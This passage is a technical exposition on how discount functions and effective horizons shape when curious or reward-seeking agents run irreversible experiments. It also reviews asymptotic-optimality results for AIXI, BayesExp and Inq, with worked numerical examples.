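Which of these readings a curious agent adopts can decide whether it opens a door. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe yield of 0.1 bits per step, and assigns half its belief to programs that get stuck as soon as the door opens. If it interprets this as an even chance of dying, it stays away, because it would open the door only if the safe yield were below 0.091 bits per step. If it instead treats the programs as merely defective and its survival as certain, it gives up only one step of safe work by opening the door, and would do so for any expected gain above 0.1 bits (own calculation).

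## Horizons that move or grow as the agent ages

Geometric discounting gives the agent an effective horizon of constant length, so the geometric threshold r/(1 − γ) is the same at every age. Under other discount functions, the horizon's length changes as the agent ages, so an agent may run a final experiment at one age and refuse it at another.

### Five discount functions

Leike lists four discount functions with their effective horizons. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) favours a fifth, the universal discount, which gives step t a weight of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t. The table shows how many steps carry 90% of the remaining weight at three ages (own calculation).

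| Discount function | Weight of step t | Age 10 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | equal up to step 1,000, then 0 | 892 | 811 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0.9^t | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | 20 | 52 | 151 |
| Power, β = 2 | t^(−2) | 86 | 896 | 8,996 |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | not computable | not computable | not computable |

A power discount has weights t^(−β), where t is the agent's age and β is above 1. Leike gives its effective horizon as about (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1) · t, where ε is the share of the weight beyond the horizon. With ε = 10%, the horizon is nine times the agent's age when β = 2 and 99 times when β = 1.5.

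Under subgeometric discounting, the horizon grows only with the square root of age. Leike's table lists the horizon as −√t · log ε + (log ε)², but his definition and his approximation for the remaining weight, 2e^(−√t), give −2√t · log ε + (log ε)². The figures above agree with the second formula (own calculation).

Hutter objects that a geometric discount makes the designer choose a time scale, 1/(1 − γ), even though the agent's lifetime is usually unknown. Under a power discount, the agent's age sets the time scale. He compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

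The universal discount gives most steps t a weight of at most 1/t, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and the steps with those numbers keep a comparatively large weight. As a result, the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function, and the weights do not fall steadily. Step 2^1000 can weigh far more than a typical step shortly before it, so a curious agent could have a reason to postpone an experiment until then.

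### Why power discounting makes a young agent rash

As before, the final experiment yields b bits and the safe ones r bits per step forever. At age t, running the final experiment now is worth γ(t) · b, and continuing with safe experiments forever is worth r · Γ(t). The agent prefers the final experiment when

b > r · Γ(t)/γ(t)

For power discounting, the right side is about r · t/(β − 1), so the yield the agent requires grows in proportion to its age. The table shows this yield in bits when each safe experiment is worth 1 bit (own calculation).

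| Discount function | Age 1 | Age 10 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Subgeometric | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.5 | 63.7 |
| Power, β = 2 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 100.5 | 1,000.5 |

An agent with power discounting is most reckless when it is young. If β is 2, the agent runs a 12-bit final experiment at once if it becomes available by age 11, but never runs it if it first becomes available at age 12 or later. The geometric agent in the table runs the same experiment immediately at any age.

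The agent only has to compare running the experiment now with never running it. Waiting one step at age t loses about b · β/t and gains r. The loss shrinks with age but the gain does not, so if any wait is better than running the experiment now, waiting forever is best.

For the same reason, looking one step ahead is not enough. At age 15, running one safe experiment and then the final 12-bit experiment is worth 11.5 bits, so a one-step comparison favours running the final experiment now. But never running it is worth 15.5 bits. The one-step comparison gives the wrong answer at every age from 12 to 22 (own calculation).

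Age has the same effect on whether the agent opens a door that may be a trap. With β = 2 and a 50% chance of a trap, the agent opens the door at age 1 if the safe option yields less than 0.76 bits per step. This threshold falls to 0.17 bits at age 10 and 0.02 bits at age 100 (own calculation).

Power discounting can also be read as the discounting of an agent that may be interrupted at any step but does not know how likely that is. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that many discount functions are weighted averages of geometric ones. The weights t^(−2) are the average of γ^(t−1) over factors γ between 0 and 1, when the agent's belief about γ has density −ln γ. Such an agent initially gives itself only a 25% chance of reaching its second step. Each step it completes is evidence that interruptions are rare, so its estimated chance of reaching the next step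 rises to 83% at age 10 and 98% at age 100 (own calculation).

A growing horizon also limits which convergence proofs apply. Leike and Hutter note that one long-run guarantee requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results only to discounts that decay faster than a geometric sequence.

### When the safe gains fall as well

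The coin of unknown bias gives a different pattern. An agent that has tossed it since step 1 expects about 1/(2t) nats from the next toss at age t. Under power discounting, postponing the final experiment by one step costs about b · β/t. Both amounts shrink in proportion to 1/t, so their ranking stays the same as the agent ages. The agent runs the final experiment almost at once if

b > 1/(2β)

and otherwise never runs it. With β = 2, the dividing line is about 0.25 nats (own calculation).

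A geometric agent, by contrast, eventually runs any final experiment that yields any information, because what it loses by waiting does not shrink over time. The next table compares the two with the subgeometric discount for final experiments worth 0.2 and 0.5 nats (own calculation).

| Discount function | b = 0.2 nats | b = 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | after about 23 tosses | after 7 or 8 tosses |
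| Subgeometric | after about 15 tosses | at once |
| Power, β = 2 | never | at once |

The subgeometric agent also eventually runs every such experiment, because its loss from waiting shrinks only as 1/√t, more slowly than the gains from the coin do.

These figures assume that the agent and the coin start together. If an agent with β = 2 first finds the coin and the 0.5-nat experiment at age 1,000, it loses only about 0.001 nats by waiting one step. It tosses the coin about 1,000 times before running the final experiment (own calculation), whereas the geometric agent behaves the same at any age.

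### A window that moves with the agent

With a moving horizon, the agent shifts its planning window forward at every step. It gives equal weight to every step inside the window and no weight to later steps.

Suppose the window is ten steps long, the final experiment yields 12 bits and each safe one yields 1 bit. At step 1 the best plan puts the final experiment on step 10, as with the ten-step deadline earlier. At step 2 the window extends to step 11, so the agent moves the final experiment to step 11. The agent postpones it again at every later step, so it never runs the final experiment even though every plan includes it (own calculation).

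If the safe supply is steady and endless, the agent gives up only the 12 bits. The loss can be proportionally much greater when the safe gains fall. After 1,000 tosses of the coin, the agent has learned about 3.04 nats and may still be postponing a final experiment worth 5. If the safe gains reach zero, running the final experiment now is as good as running it later in the window, so the agent's tie-breaking rule determines when it runs the experiment.

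A one-step window has the opposite effect, because the agent runs the final experiment as soon as it yields more than the next safe one. If the window is lengthened to two steps, an agent that would have run the final experiment at once never runs it (own calculation).

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an even simpler example with rewards. The agent can take 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 the step after, and so on, but only once. With a two-step window, it always waits for the next, slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the third offer (own calculation).

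An agent whose window grows with its age still postpones a final experiment forever, because the end of the window recedes even faster than that of a fixed-length one. A power discounter runs the experiment immediately if it yields enough (own calculation). The two can therefore differ completely for a final experiment, although Hutter suggests that a window proportional to the agent's age behaves in much the same way as power discounting.

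An unlimited horizon can also cause endless postponement. Hutter describes an agent that earns reward only on holidays and can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it will live for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and then rest for 100. The longer its life, the longer it should work first, and in the limit of an infinite life it works forever and earns nothing.

### Which discount functions keep to their plans

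Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent to use a different set of weights at each age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at age k to what happens at step t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

Multiplying all the weights by the same number as the agent ages changes none of its choices. But if the ratio of a later step's weight to an earlier step's weight changes, some choices will change too. Suppose the agent can have either 1 unit at the later step or some other amount at the earlier one. If that amount lies between the old ratio and the new one, the agent changes its mind as it ages.

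Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its plan merely because time has passed. It gives something j steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + κj), where κ is positive and a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. Take κ = 1 and an agent that can test only one of two samples. The first yields 2 bits of information at step 10, and the second yields 3 bits at step 12. At step 1 their discounted values are 0.20 and 0.25 bits, so the agent plans to test the second. At step 10 the values are 2 bits and 1 bit, so it tests the first (own calculation).

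People show similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

If the weight of a step depends only on its distance from the present, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Robert Strotz proved a version of this for continuous time in 1955. Power discounting is also time-consistent, even though its horizon grows, because it attaches its weights to fixed steps. Restarting the count at every step would turn it into a form of hyperbolic discounting. If the discount represents the chance of interruption, restarting the count would mean that the agent forgets at each step that it survived the earlier steps.

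A small inconsistency can do only limited harm. If the gain at each step is between 0 and 1, the agent's loss, measured by its first set of weights, is at most the sum of the differences between successive sets of weights. For an agent that discounts by 0.9 but plans only 100 steps ahead, this bound is as negligible as the earlier one for a single 100-step plan. For a ten-step window without discounting, the bound is 10, which is the most the window could be worth, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss (own calculation).

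Many game-playing programs nevertheless search to a fixed depth. Lattimore and Hutter report that this seldom seems to cause serious inconsistency, presumably because most games do not reward postponement as their example does.

### Agents that foresee their own changes of plan

Inconsistency can also lead to rash experiments. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews work on Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting that combines a geometric discount with an extra penalty on everything after the present step.

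Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty halves the value of all future gains. The agent has an endless supply of safe 1-bit experiments and a final experiment worth 70 bits. When it considers a future step, the penalty affects both options equally. The final experiment would have to be worth 100 bits to match the safe supply, so the agent plans never to run it. When that step arrives, the penalty no longer applies to the immediate gain. The final experiment is then worth 70 bits and the safe supply only 50.5, so the agent runs the final experiment (own calculation).

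Foreseeing this would not help the agent when the step arrives, because running the final experiment is best whatever it expects its later selves to do. The review notes a similar result in economics, where people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who foresee their own behaviour still save less than people who discount geometrically.

The agent could do better by making the final experiment unavailable one step earlier, when it would still prefer not to run it. Lattimore and Hutter call this pre-commitment and give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours away the alcohol in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening.

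They also treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game, each choosing one action and judging the outcome by its own weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history, no self would gain by changing its action while the others keep to the policy. They prove that such a policy exists under mild conditions on the environment and the weights.

This can help the agent with the ten-step window. Suppose its selves follow the rule of running the 12-bit experiment only on steps whose numbers end in 0. On steps 1 to 9, the experiment is still due within the window, so waiting is better. On step 10, waiting would delay the experiment until step 20, outside the window, and leave only ten safe bits to collect, so the agent runs it. The agent collects 21 bits in total, as it would with a fixed ten-step deadline. If the final experiment yielded fewer than 10 bits,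 the self on step 10 would prefer to wait, and the rule would fail (own calculation).

A rule based on any other final digit is also an equilibrium. If the digit is 1, the agent runs the final experiment immediately and collects only 12 bits. Lattimore and Hutter find similar multiple equilibria in their own example, and see the difficulty of choosing among them as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

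### Experiments with reward-seeking agents

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions in the AIXIjs software. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move along a chain. Six consecutive moves brought a reward of 1,000, but taking the small reward sent the agent back to the start.

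The agent already knew how this world worked. It chose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones. The search looked ten steps ahead for geometric and hyperbolic discounting and seven for power discounting. To detect inconsistency, the researchers compared each action with the one the agent had planned a step earlier. Each run lasted 200 steps.

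| Discount function | Setting | Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | factor 0.4 or less | always took the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | factor 0.5 | switched erratically | not reported |
| Geometric | factor 0.6 or more | always pursued the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | always pursued the large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ of 1.8 or more | always took the small reward | 792 |
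| Power | β = 1.01 | small reward first, large reward later | 15,412 |

In the formula, a larger κ gives distant rewards less weight. The table follows the shorter conference version by Lamont and colleagues, which matches the formula, because the full paper reverses the effect of κ.

At κ = 1.8 the agent procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then start along the chain, but it broke that plan 200 times. The researchers found no inconsistent actions under geometric or power discounting. Under power discounting, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the small and large rewards, and finally pursued only the large one.

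The settings at which the agent switched do not all follow from the printed formulas. With κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step is worth 100 now, and six small rewards together are worth about 8, so an exact planner would start along the chain immediately. An exact power discounter at step 1 would do the same, because the two values are then about 164 and 10. The short-sighted behaviour probably came from the approximate search or a detail of the code (own calculation).

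Both effects do occur in exact planning when the large reward is smaller. With a large reward of 100, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 that looks ten steps ahead procrastinates forever. With a large reward of 30, the power discounter takes the small reward for about ten steps and then switches permanently to the large one (own calculation).

Moghimi and colleagues provide evidence from more complex tasks. Fedus and colleagues had earlier trained agents with hyperbolic discounting that in effect restarted the discount at every step. Moghimi and colleagues instead fixed the discount weights at the start of each episode and let the agent's policy depend on the time. They trained both kinds of agent on 50 Atari video games, with three runs per game. Their time-consistent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It kept a significant advantage when the researchers also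 gave the inconsistent agent the time as an input, so access to the time does not fully explain the difference.

For tasks without an end, capping the ratio between the weights of successive steps below 1 limits how patient the agent can become. The discount is then hyperbolic at first and geometric later. A curious agent with this discount would require more and more from a final experiment as it aged, until its threshold settled at the geometric value for the capped factor.

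Discounting affects an information-seeker's planning in the same way as a reward-seeker's, because expected information gains add up as rewards do. However, the particular behaviour in the AIXIjs test does not carry over. Lamont and colleagues' agent already knew its world, and an information-seeker with that knowledge would expect to learn nothing from either action. The large reward was also available again every six moves, whereas a fact can be learned only once, and no action in that world was irreversible.

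A longer horizon also does not correct a poor measure of learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an environment in which agents drawn to noise, such as the entropy-seeker, neglect an informative inspection under every proper discount. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not change their preferred plan.

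## What is proved about the long run, and for which horizons

The examples so far used particular experiments with known yields. Researchers have also proved general results about how agents behave in the long run, in any world from a very broad class. Many of these results hold only for some horizons, and horizons that grow in proportion to the agent's age cause the most difficulty.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

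The standard definitions come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, and concern agents that seek rewards between 0 and 1. After the history up to step t, the value of a policy π in the true world is its discounted future reward, divided by the remaining weight:

V(π, t) = [ γ(t) · r(t) + γ(t+1) · r(t+1) + … ] / Γ(t)

In a world that contains chance, this is an expected value. Let V*(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history, including policies designed by someone who knows the true world. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world on the list,

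V*(t) − V(π, t) → 0 as t grows

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. In worlds that contain chance, this must happen with probability 1.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality with two slot machines, one that pays out two thirds of the time and another that pays out one third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only has to choose it on a share of steps that approaches 1.

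Suppose an agent plays the worse machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is about 0.033 below the best possible whenever it is about to play the worse machine, so it is not strongly optimal. It is still weakly optimal, because its average gap over the first million steps is about 0.000006 (own calculation).

Without the division by Γ(t), all values would shrink to zero along with the discount weights, and every policy would be optimal in the limit. The definitions also require some weight to remain at every step, so they do not apply to an agent with a fixed horizon.

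### What knowledge-seekers learn

Any agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Leike proves that, whichever policy the agent follows, the value the mixture predicts for that policy converges to its true value. This holds for every discount function, but only for the policy the agent follows, so the agent may never discover that another policy would have been better.

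Knowledge-seekers have stronger guarantees. Orseau proved that his original agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Orseau and colleagues proved that in random worlds, the information-gain maximiser learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

The reason lies in the formula for expected information gain, Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ). None of its terms is negative, so the term for the true world μ cannot exceed the whole sum. For any plan, it follows that

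KL(μ ‖ ξ) ≤ (information expected from the plan) / w(μ)

where w(μ) is the agent's current belief in the true world. Suppose this belief is 0.2 and no ten-step plan offers more than 0.001 bits. The divergence is then at most 0.005 bits for every ten-step plan. The mixture's probability for any outcome of any such plan is within about 4 percentage points of the true one, whether or not the agent ever carries out the plan (own calculation).

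The argument fails if the agent's belief in the true world can shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues rule this out by showing that the reciprocal of this belief stays the same on average from one step to the next. Suppose world B is true in the earlier lamp example, so red and green are equally likely. The reciprocal starts at 2 and becomes 3 after red or 1 after green, which average to 2. If the agent's belief in the true world starts at 0.5, the chance that it ever falls to 0.005 is therefore at most 1% (own calculation).

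The information on offer must also shrink to zero, and this is where the horizon matters. Suppose the agent has a finite information budget and is time consistent, and its discount weights never rise. The following argument then applies (own calculation):

- Let R(t) be the undiscounted information that the agent still expects to collect from step t onward under its own policy. This is the remainder of a finite total, so it goes to zero with probability 1.
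- Give the current step a weight of 1. The later weights are then at most 1, so the discounted value of the agent's plan is at most R(t).
- The agent has chosen the best discounted plan. Any other plan of m steps therefore offers at most R(t) · γ(t)/γ(t+m−1) bits.

With geometric discounting, the ratio γ(t)/γ(t+m−1) does not change with the agent's age t, so the information in every plan of m steps goes to zero. With power discounting and β = 2, the ratio is about 100 even for a plan that lasts nine times the agent's age. The agent therefore eventually learns what would happen over its whole effective horizon, even though that horizon keeps growing.

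Without a finite information budget, the agent may never run the final experiment. The agent with power discounting kept tossing a coin, which offers unlimited information, and never ran a final experiment worth 0.2 nats. With a finite budget, the steadily falling gains from safe experiments eventually fall faster than the loss from waiting, so the agent runs the final experiment.

It can also fail if the agent is not time consistent. Suppose the safe experiments yield ½, ¼, ⅛ bits and so on, and a final experiment would settle a yes-or-no question. An agent with a two-step moving window postpones the final experiment forever, as in the earlier examples, so it never learns the answer even though the budget is only 2 bits (own calculation).

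### What convergence means when the value shrinks to zero

A suitable benchmark for a curious agent is the plan that would teach it most, given that the true world is μ. The value of this plan is the largest KL(μ ‖ ξ) that any available plan offers. A reward-seeker can be compared with an agent that already knows the world, but this comparison makes no sense for a curious agent because an agent with that knowledge has nothing left to learn.

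This benchmark goes to zero as the available information does. So with a finite budget, a curious agent satisfies the definition if it eventually has nothing left to learn from the experiments still available. A very slow agent can satisfy it, but an agent that never experiments does not, because the information remains available to it.

The gap between an agent's value and the best policy's value can go to zero even if the agent wastes half its steps. Suppose the only experiment is tossing the coin of unknown bias, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tosses it only on every second step. From any history, it collects about half the discounted information it could. But the information available after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the gap still goes to zero. The agent would fail a stricter test that required the ratio of the two values to approach 1 (own calculation).

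### An agent that enters a trap at step 1

Both definitions compare a policy with the best policy available from the history the agent has reached, so neither accounts for opportunities the agent has already destroyed. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it leads itself into an inescapable "hell" state, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that kills itself on the first step and receives no reward afterwards.

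The same is true of curious agents. Suppose there are 100 safe experiments worth 1 bit each, and a one-way door into an empty room. Going through the door also yields 1 bit. One agent goes through the door at step 1 and learns 1 bit in total. Another runs all the safe experiments first and learns 101 bits. Both are strongly asymptotically optimal, because neither has anything left to learn after its last experiment (own calculation).

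Under the convergence theorems, an agent may therefore run irreversible experiments early, but it doesn't have to. The theorems only rule out an agent that leaves the door closed forever while it could still learn something by opening it.

A definition that compared policies from the first step would be too demanding. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Any policy that does well in one of the two possible worlds does badly in the other, and choosing at random loses half the reward on average in both (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues cite Hutter's finding that no policy can guarantee a bounded total loss when an agent must consider many worlds with different traps.

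### Discounts for which no policy succeeds

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, his ideal reward-seeker, was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some worlds.

Cohen and colleagues show how this happens in a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward. It divides the other half among the steps at which the reward could start, with earlier steps more likely than later ones.

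At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing action 0, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability it assigns to action 1 never giving a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

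A reward-seeker therefore needs a reason to explore beyond its expected reward. Lattimore and Hutter proved that for some discount functions no amount of exploration is enough. Their list of worlds contains every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, and their policies are deterministic too, so the same history always leads to the same action. They reached three negative results:

- For any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
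- For any discount function, no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- For the discount function γ(k) = 1/(k(k+1)), no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

The proof of the strong optimality result starts with a world where the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. In this world, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", where a long run covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a long run is three steps (own calculation).

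The proof then uses a second world, identical to the first until the agent has made its last long run of "down". After that, one more long run would unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at ½ or less, while the best policy achieves at least ¾.

The result about computable policies has a shorter proof. If a computer can calculate the agent's next action, it can also simulate a world that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

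The third discount function is nearly the same as power discounting with β = 2, so its horizon also grows in proportion to the agent's age. In this proof, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives ¼, and the agent can unlock a higher reward only by choosing "down" at every step from some step t to step 2t. Each run takes up half the agent's life so far and pulls its average value at least 1/64 below the best possible. If the agent makes these runs infinitely often, its average value cannot converge in the world where they unlock nothing, and if it eventually stops, it misses the higher reward in a world where a later run would unlock it.

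The obstacle is the reward the agent gives up while exploring. An information-gain maximiser gives up no reward, so it can learn its world with a finite budget under the same discount function.

With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. The agent keeps a numbered list of possible worlds and normally acts as if it were in the first one consistent with its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions lasting log n steps. The bursts become rarer but longer, so they eventually last long enough to reveal any error that matters within the agent's constant horizon.

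They expected this result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and the impossibility result to extend to horizons that grow at least in proportion to its age. This left the question open for horizons that grow at rates in between, such as the square root of age under subgeometric discounting.

They also considered dropping discounting and allowing only worlds where the total reward is at most 1. The agent then faces a fixed stock of reward, much as a curious agent faces a fixed stock of information. All the negative results still hold, but the positive one no longer does.

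### BayesExp and the cost of exploring for a whole horizon

Lattimore and Hutter later combined an ideal reward-seeker with a knowledge-seeker in an agent called BayesExp, which Leike revised. As Cohen and colleagues describe the revised version, it normally maximises expected reward, but whenever the available information exceeds a threshold, it explores as a knowledge-seeker for a period related to its effective horizon. The threshold falls over time.

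A finite information budget limits how often the agent explores. With a budget of 10 bits and a constant threshold of 0.1 bits, the agent expects to start at most 100 exploration phases. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon covering 90% of the remaining discount weight, each phase lasts 22 steps, so the agent expects to explore for at most 2,200 steps in total. Both limits apply to averages over the agent's beliefs. In a world that had a prior probability of 0.01, the guaranteed limits are 100 times larger (own calculation).

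The length of a phase depends on the discount function, as the table shows (own calculation).

| Discount function | Phase starting at age 100 | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 22 steps | 22 | 22 |
| Subgeometric | 52 | 466 | 4,611 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 900 | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |

With the last discount function, a phase that starts at age t ends at age 10t. By then, the agent has spent at least 90% of its life exploring.

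A constant threshold allows only finitely many phases under any discount, but it leaves the agent with errors too small to trigger another phase. The threshold therefore has to fall to zero. Let ε(t) be the threshold at age t, and use the same number as the share of weight beyond the horizon H. By age t, the agent expects to have started at most budget/ε(t) phases. If the horizon never shrinks, each phase is at most H(t, ε(t)) steps long. The share of its life spent exploring goes to zero if

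H(t, ε(t)) / (ε(t) · t) → 0

A threshold that falls to zero slowly enough can satisfy this condition if and only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age (own calculation). Leike and Hutter note the same limit on horizons for a long-run guarantee. It allows geometric and subgeometric discounting but excludes power discounting.

The convergence can be slow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a budget of 10 bits and a threshold of 1/√t, exploration takes up at most 66% of the agent's life by age one million and at most 3% by age one billion (own calculation).

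The exploration phases can also make BayesExp more reckless than a purely curious agent with the same discount factor. In an earlier example, a curious agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and an endless supply of 1-bit safe experiments ran a 5-bit final experiment only when it faced a deadline. BayesExp treats each phase as a fixed horizon, so if it maximises undiscounted information within a 22-step phase, it runs the final experiment on the last step (own calculation).

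### Inq and bounded horizons

The reward-seeking agent by Cohen and colleagues that explores more often when it expects to learn more is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It considers "expeditions" of every length. An expedition of m steps is the plan that maximises the expected information gain over those m steps, without discounting. At each step, Inq can start a new expedition or take the next action of one that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the action for a given expedition with probability

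min[ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · (information expected from the expedition) ]

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. Otherwise, it takes the action that maximises its expected reward. The limit of 1/(m²(m+1)) keeps the probabilities for all expeditions from adding up to more than 1.

Inq does not commit to finishing an expedition, so to complete an m-step expedition it has to choose that expedition at random m times in a row. This makes completed long expeditions rare. At the maximum probabilities, the guaranteed chance of completion is 1 in 2 for a one-step expedition, 1 in 144 for two steps and 1 in 46,656 for three (own calculation). If the agent often had to finish long expeditions, its value would repeatedly fall far below the best possible.

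Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including those that contain chance, if its effective horizon is bounded. The horizon is bounded if, for any fraction of the remaining discount weight, some fixed number of steps covers all but that fraction, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting meets this condition. Lattimore and Hutter's result rules out such optimality for every deterministic policy, but it doesn't apply to Inq, which chooses some actions at random. Inq can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero, for example if that probability is 1/t at step t.

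The proof has four main steps:

- The finite information budget forces the probability of every expedition to go to zero, because each expedition that Inq completes uses up some of the budget.
- The most informative expedition of each length therefore offers less and less information, and so does every other plan of that length.
- Since the belief in the true world stays above zero, Inq's predictions become accurate for every plan of m steps.
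- With a bounded horizon, a single m covers nearly all the remaining weight at every age, so accurate predictions for m steps are enough to choose well.

The last step fails if the horizon keeps growing. Inq's predictions become accurate over any fixed number of future steps, but they may never become accurate over a period that lengthens as the agent ages. Cohen and colleagues suspected that Inq's guarantee would not hold for an unbounded horizon and, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable worlds, but left both questions open. In their 2020 paper, the guarantee is still limited to geometric or similar discounting.

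A random policy can get around the impossibility proof for 1/(k(k+1)), so the proof does not settle the question. Suppose the agent starts a run of "down" at ages 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives up at each step of run j with probability (ln j)/2^j. Run j then reaches the required length with probability about 1/j. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many runs and eventually unlocks the reward if there is one.

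The expected length of run j is at most about 1/(ln j) of the agent's age, so the expected loss from exploring still goes to zero. The policy is therefore strongly optimal in all the worlds used in that proof, but this does not show that some policy is strongly optimal in every computable world (own calculation).

Strong optimality does not make Inq avoid a final experiment. Suppose again that the final experiment yields 5 bits and each safe one yields 1 bit. The best one-step expedition is always the final experiment, and with η = 1, Inq takes it with probability at least one half at every step. Its chance of avoiding the final experiment for ten steps is less than 0.1%, whatever its discount factor (own calculation).

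### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Such behaviour follows partly from asymptotic optimality itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, and one assumption about the true world holds, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event, with more than some fixed positive probability, by following some computable plan for a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem covers any event, including the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, the paper calls the agent incapacitated, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability to act. The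 paper acknowledges that the word does not suit a chess program, which can never destroy itself.

The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true world has a value approaching 1, the value of receiving nearly the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not do so for nearly all of its effective horizon.

The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which the agent could pull a lever, but it stops after n pulls. Another computable world is identical up to that point, but there the next pull brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to be optimal in both worlds and cannot tell them apart without pulling the lever again, so it must pull the lever infinitely often.

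If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls (own calculation) and no chance of surviving forever. For a weakly optimal agent, the theorem covers only plans the agent could start in situations that recur on a positive share of all steps.

The theorem's only assumption about the discount function is that its total weight is finite, although whether a world meets the No Heaven condition can depend on the discount. The theorem also does not specify when the dangerous action happens, so an agent that pulls the lever at step 1 and one that first pulls it after a billion steps can both satisfy it.

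According to the paper, the same result applies to Inq and BayesExp without the No Heaven assumption. It also applies to Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a world at random according to the agent's beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the true one. AIXI can avoid this outcome because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, a decision the paper describes as reasonable.

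A finite budget also kept the information-gain maximiser from avoiding a doubtful door forever. By the same argument, it must keep trying everything if its list contains every computable world, it is time consistent, and it discounts geometrically or by a power of its age. Suppose it has pulled the lever n times. Its list contains a world that matches the true one so far but in which pull n + 1 does something new. No evidence can favour the true world over this alternative until the agent pulls the lever again, so its belief in the alternative stays above some positive level. Another pull would therefore still provide information, as opening the door would have. The agent eventually pulls the lever again, unless it loses access to it (own calculation).

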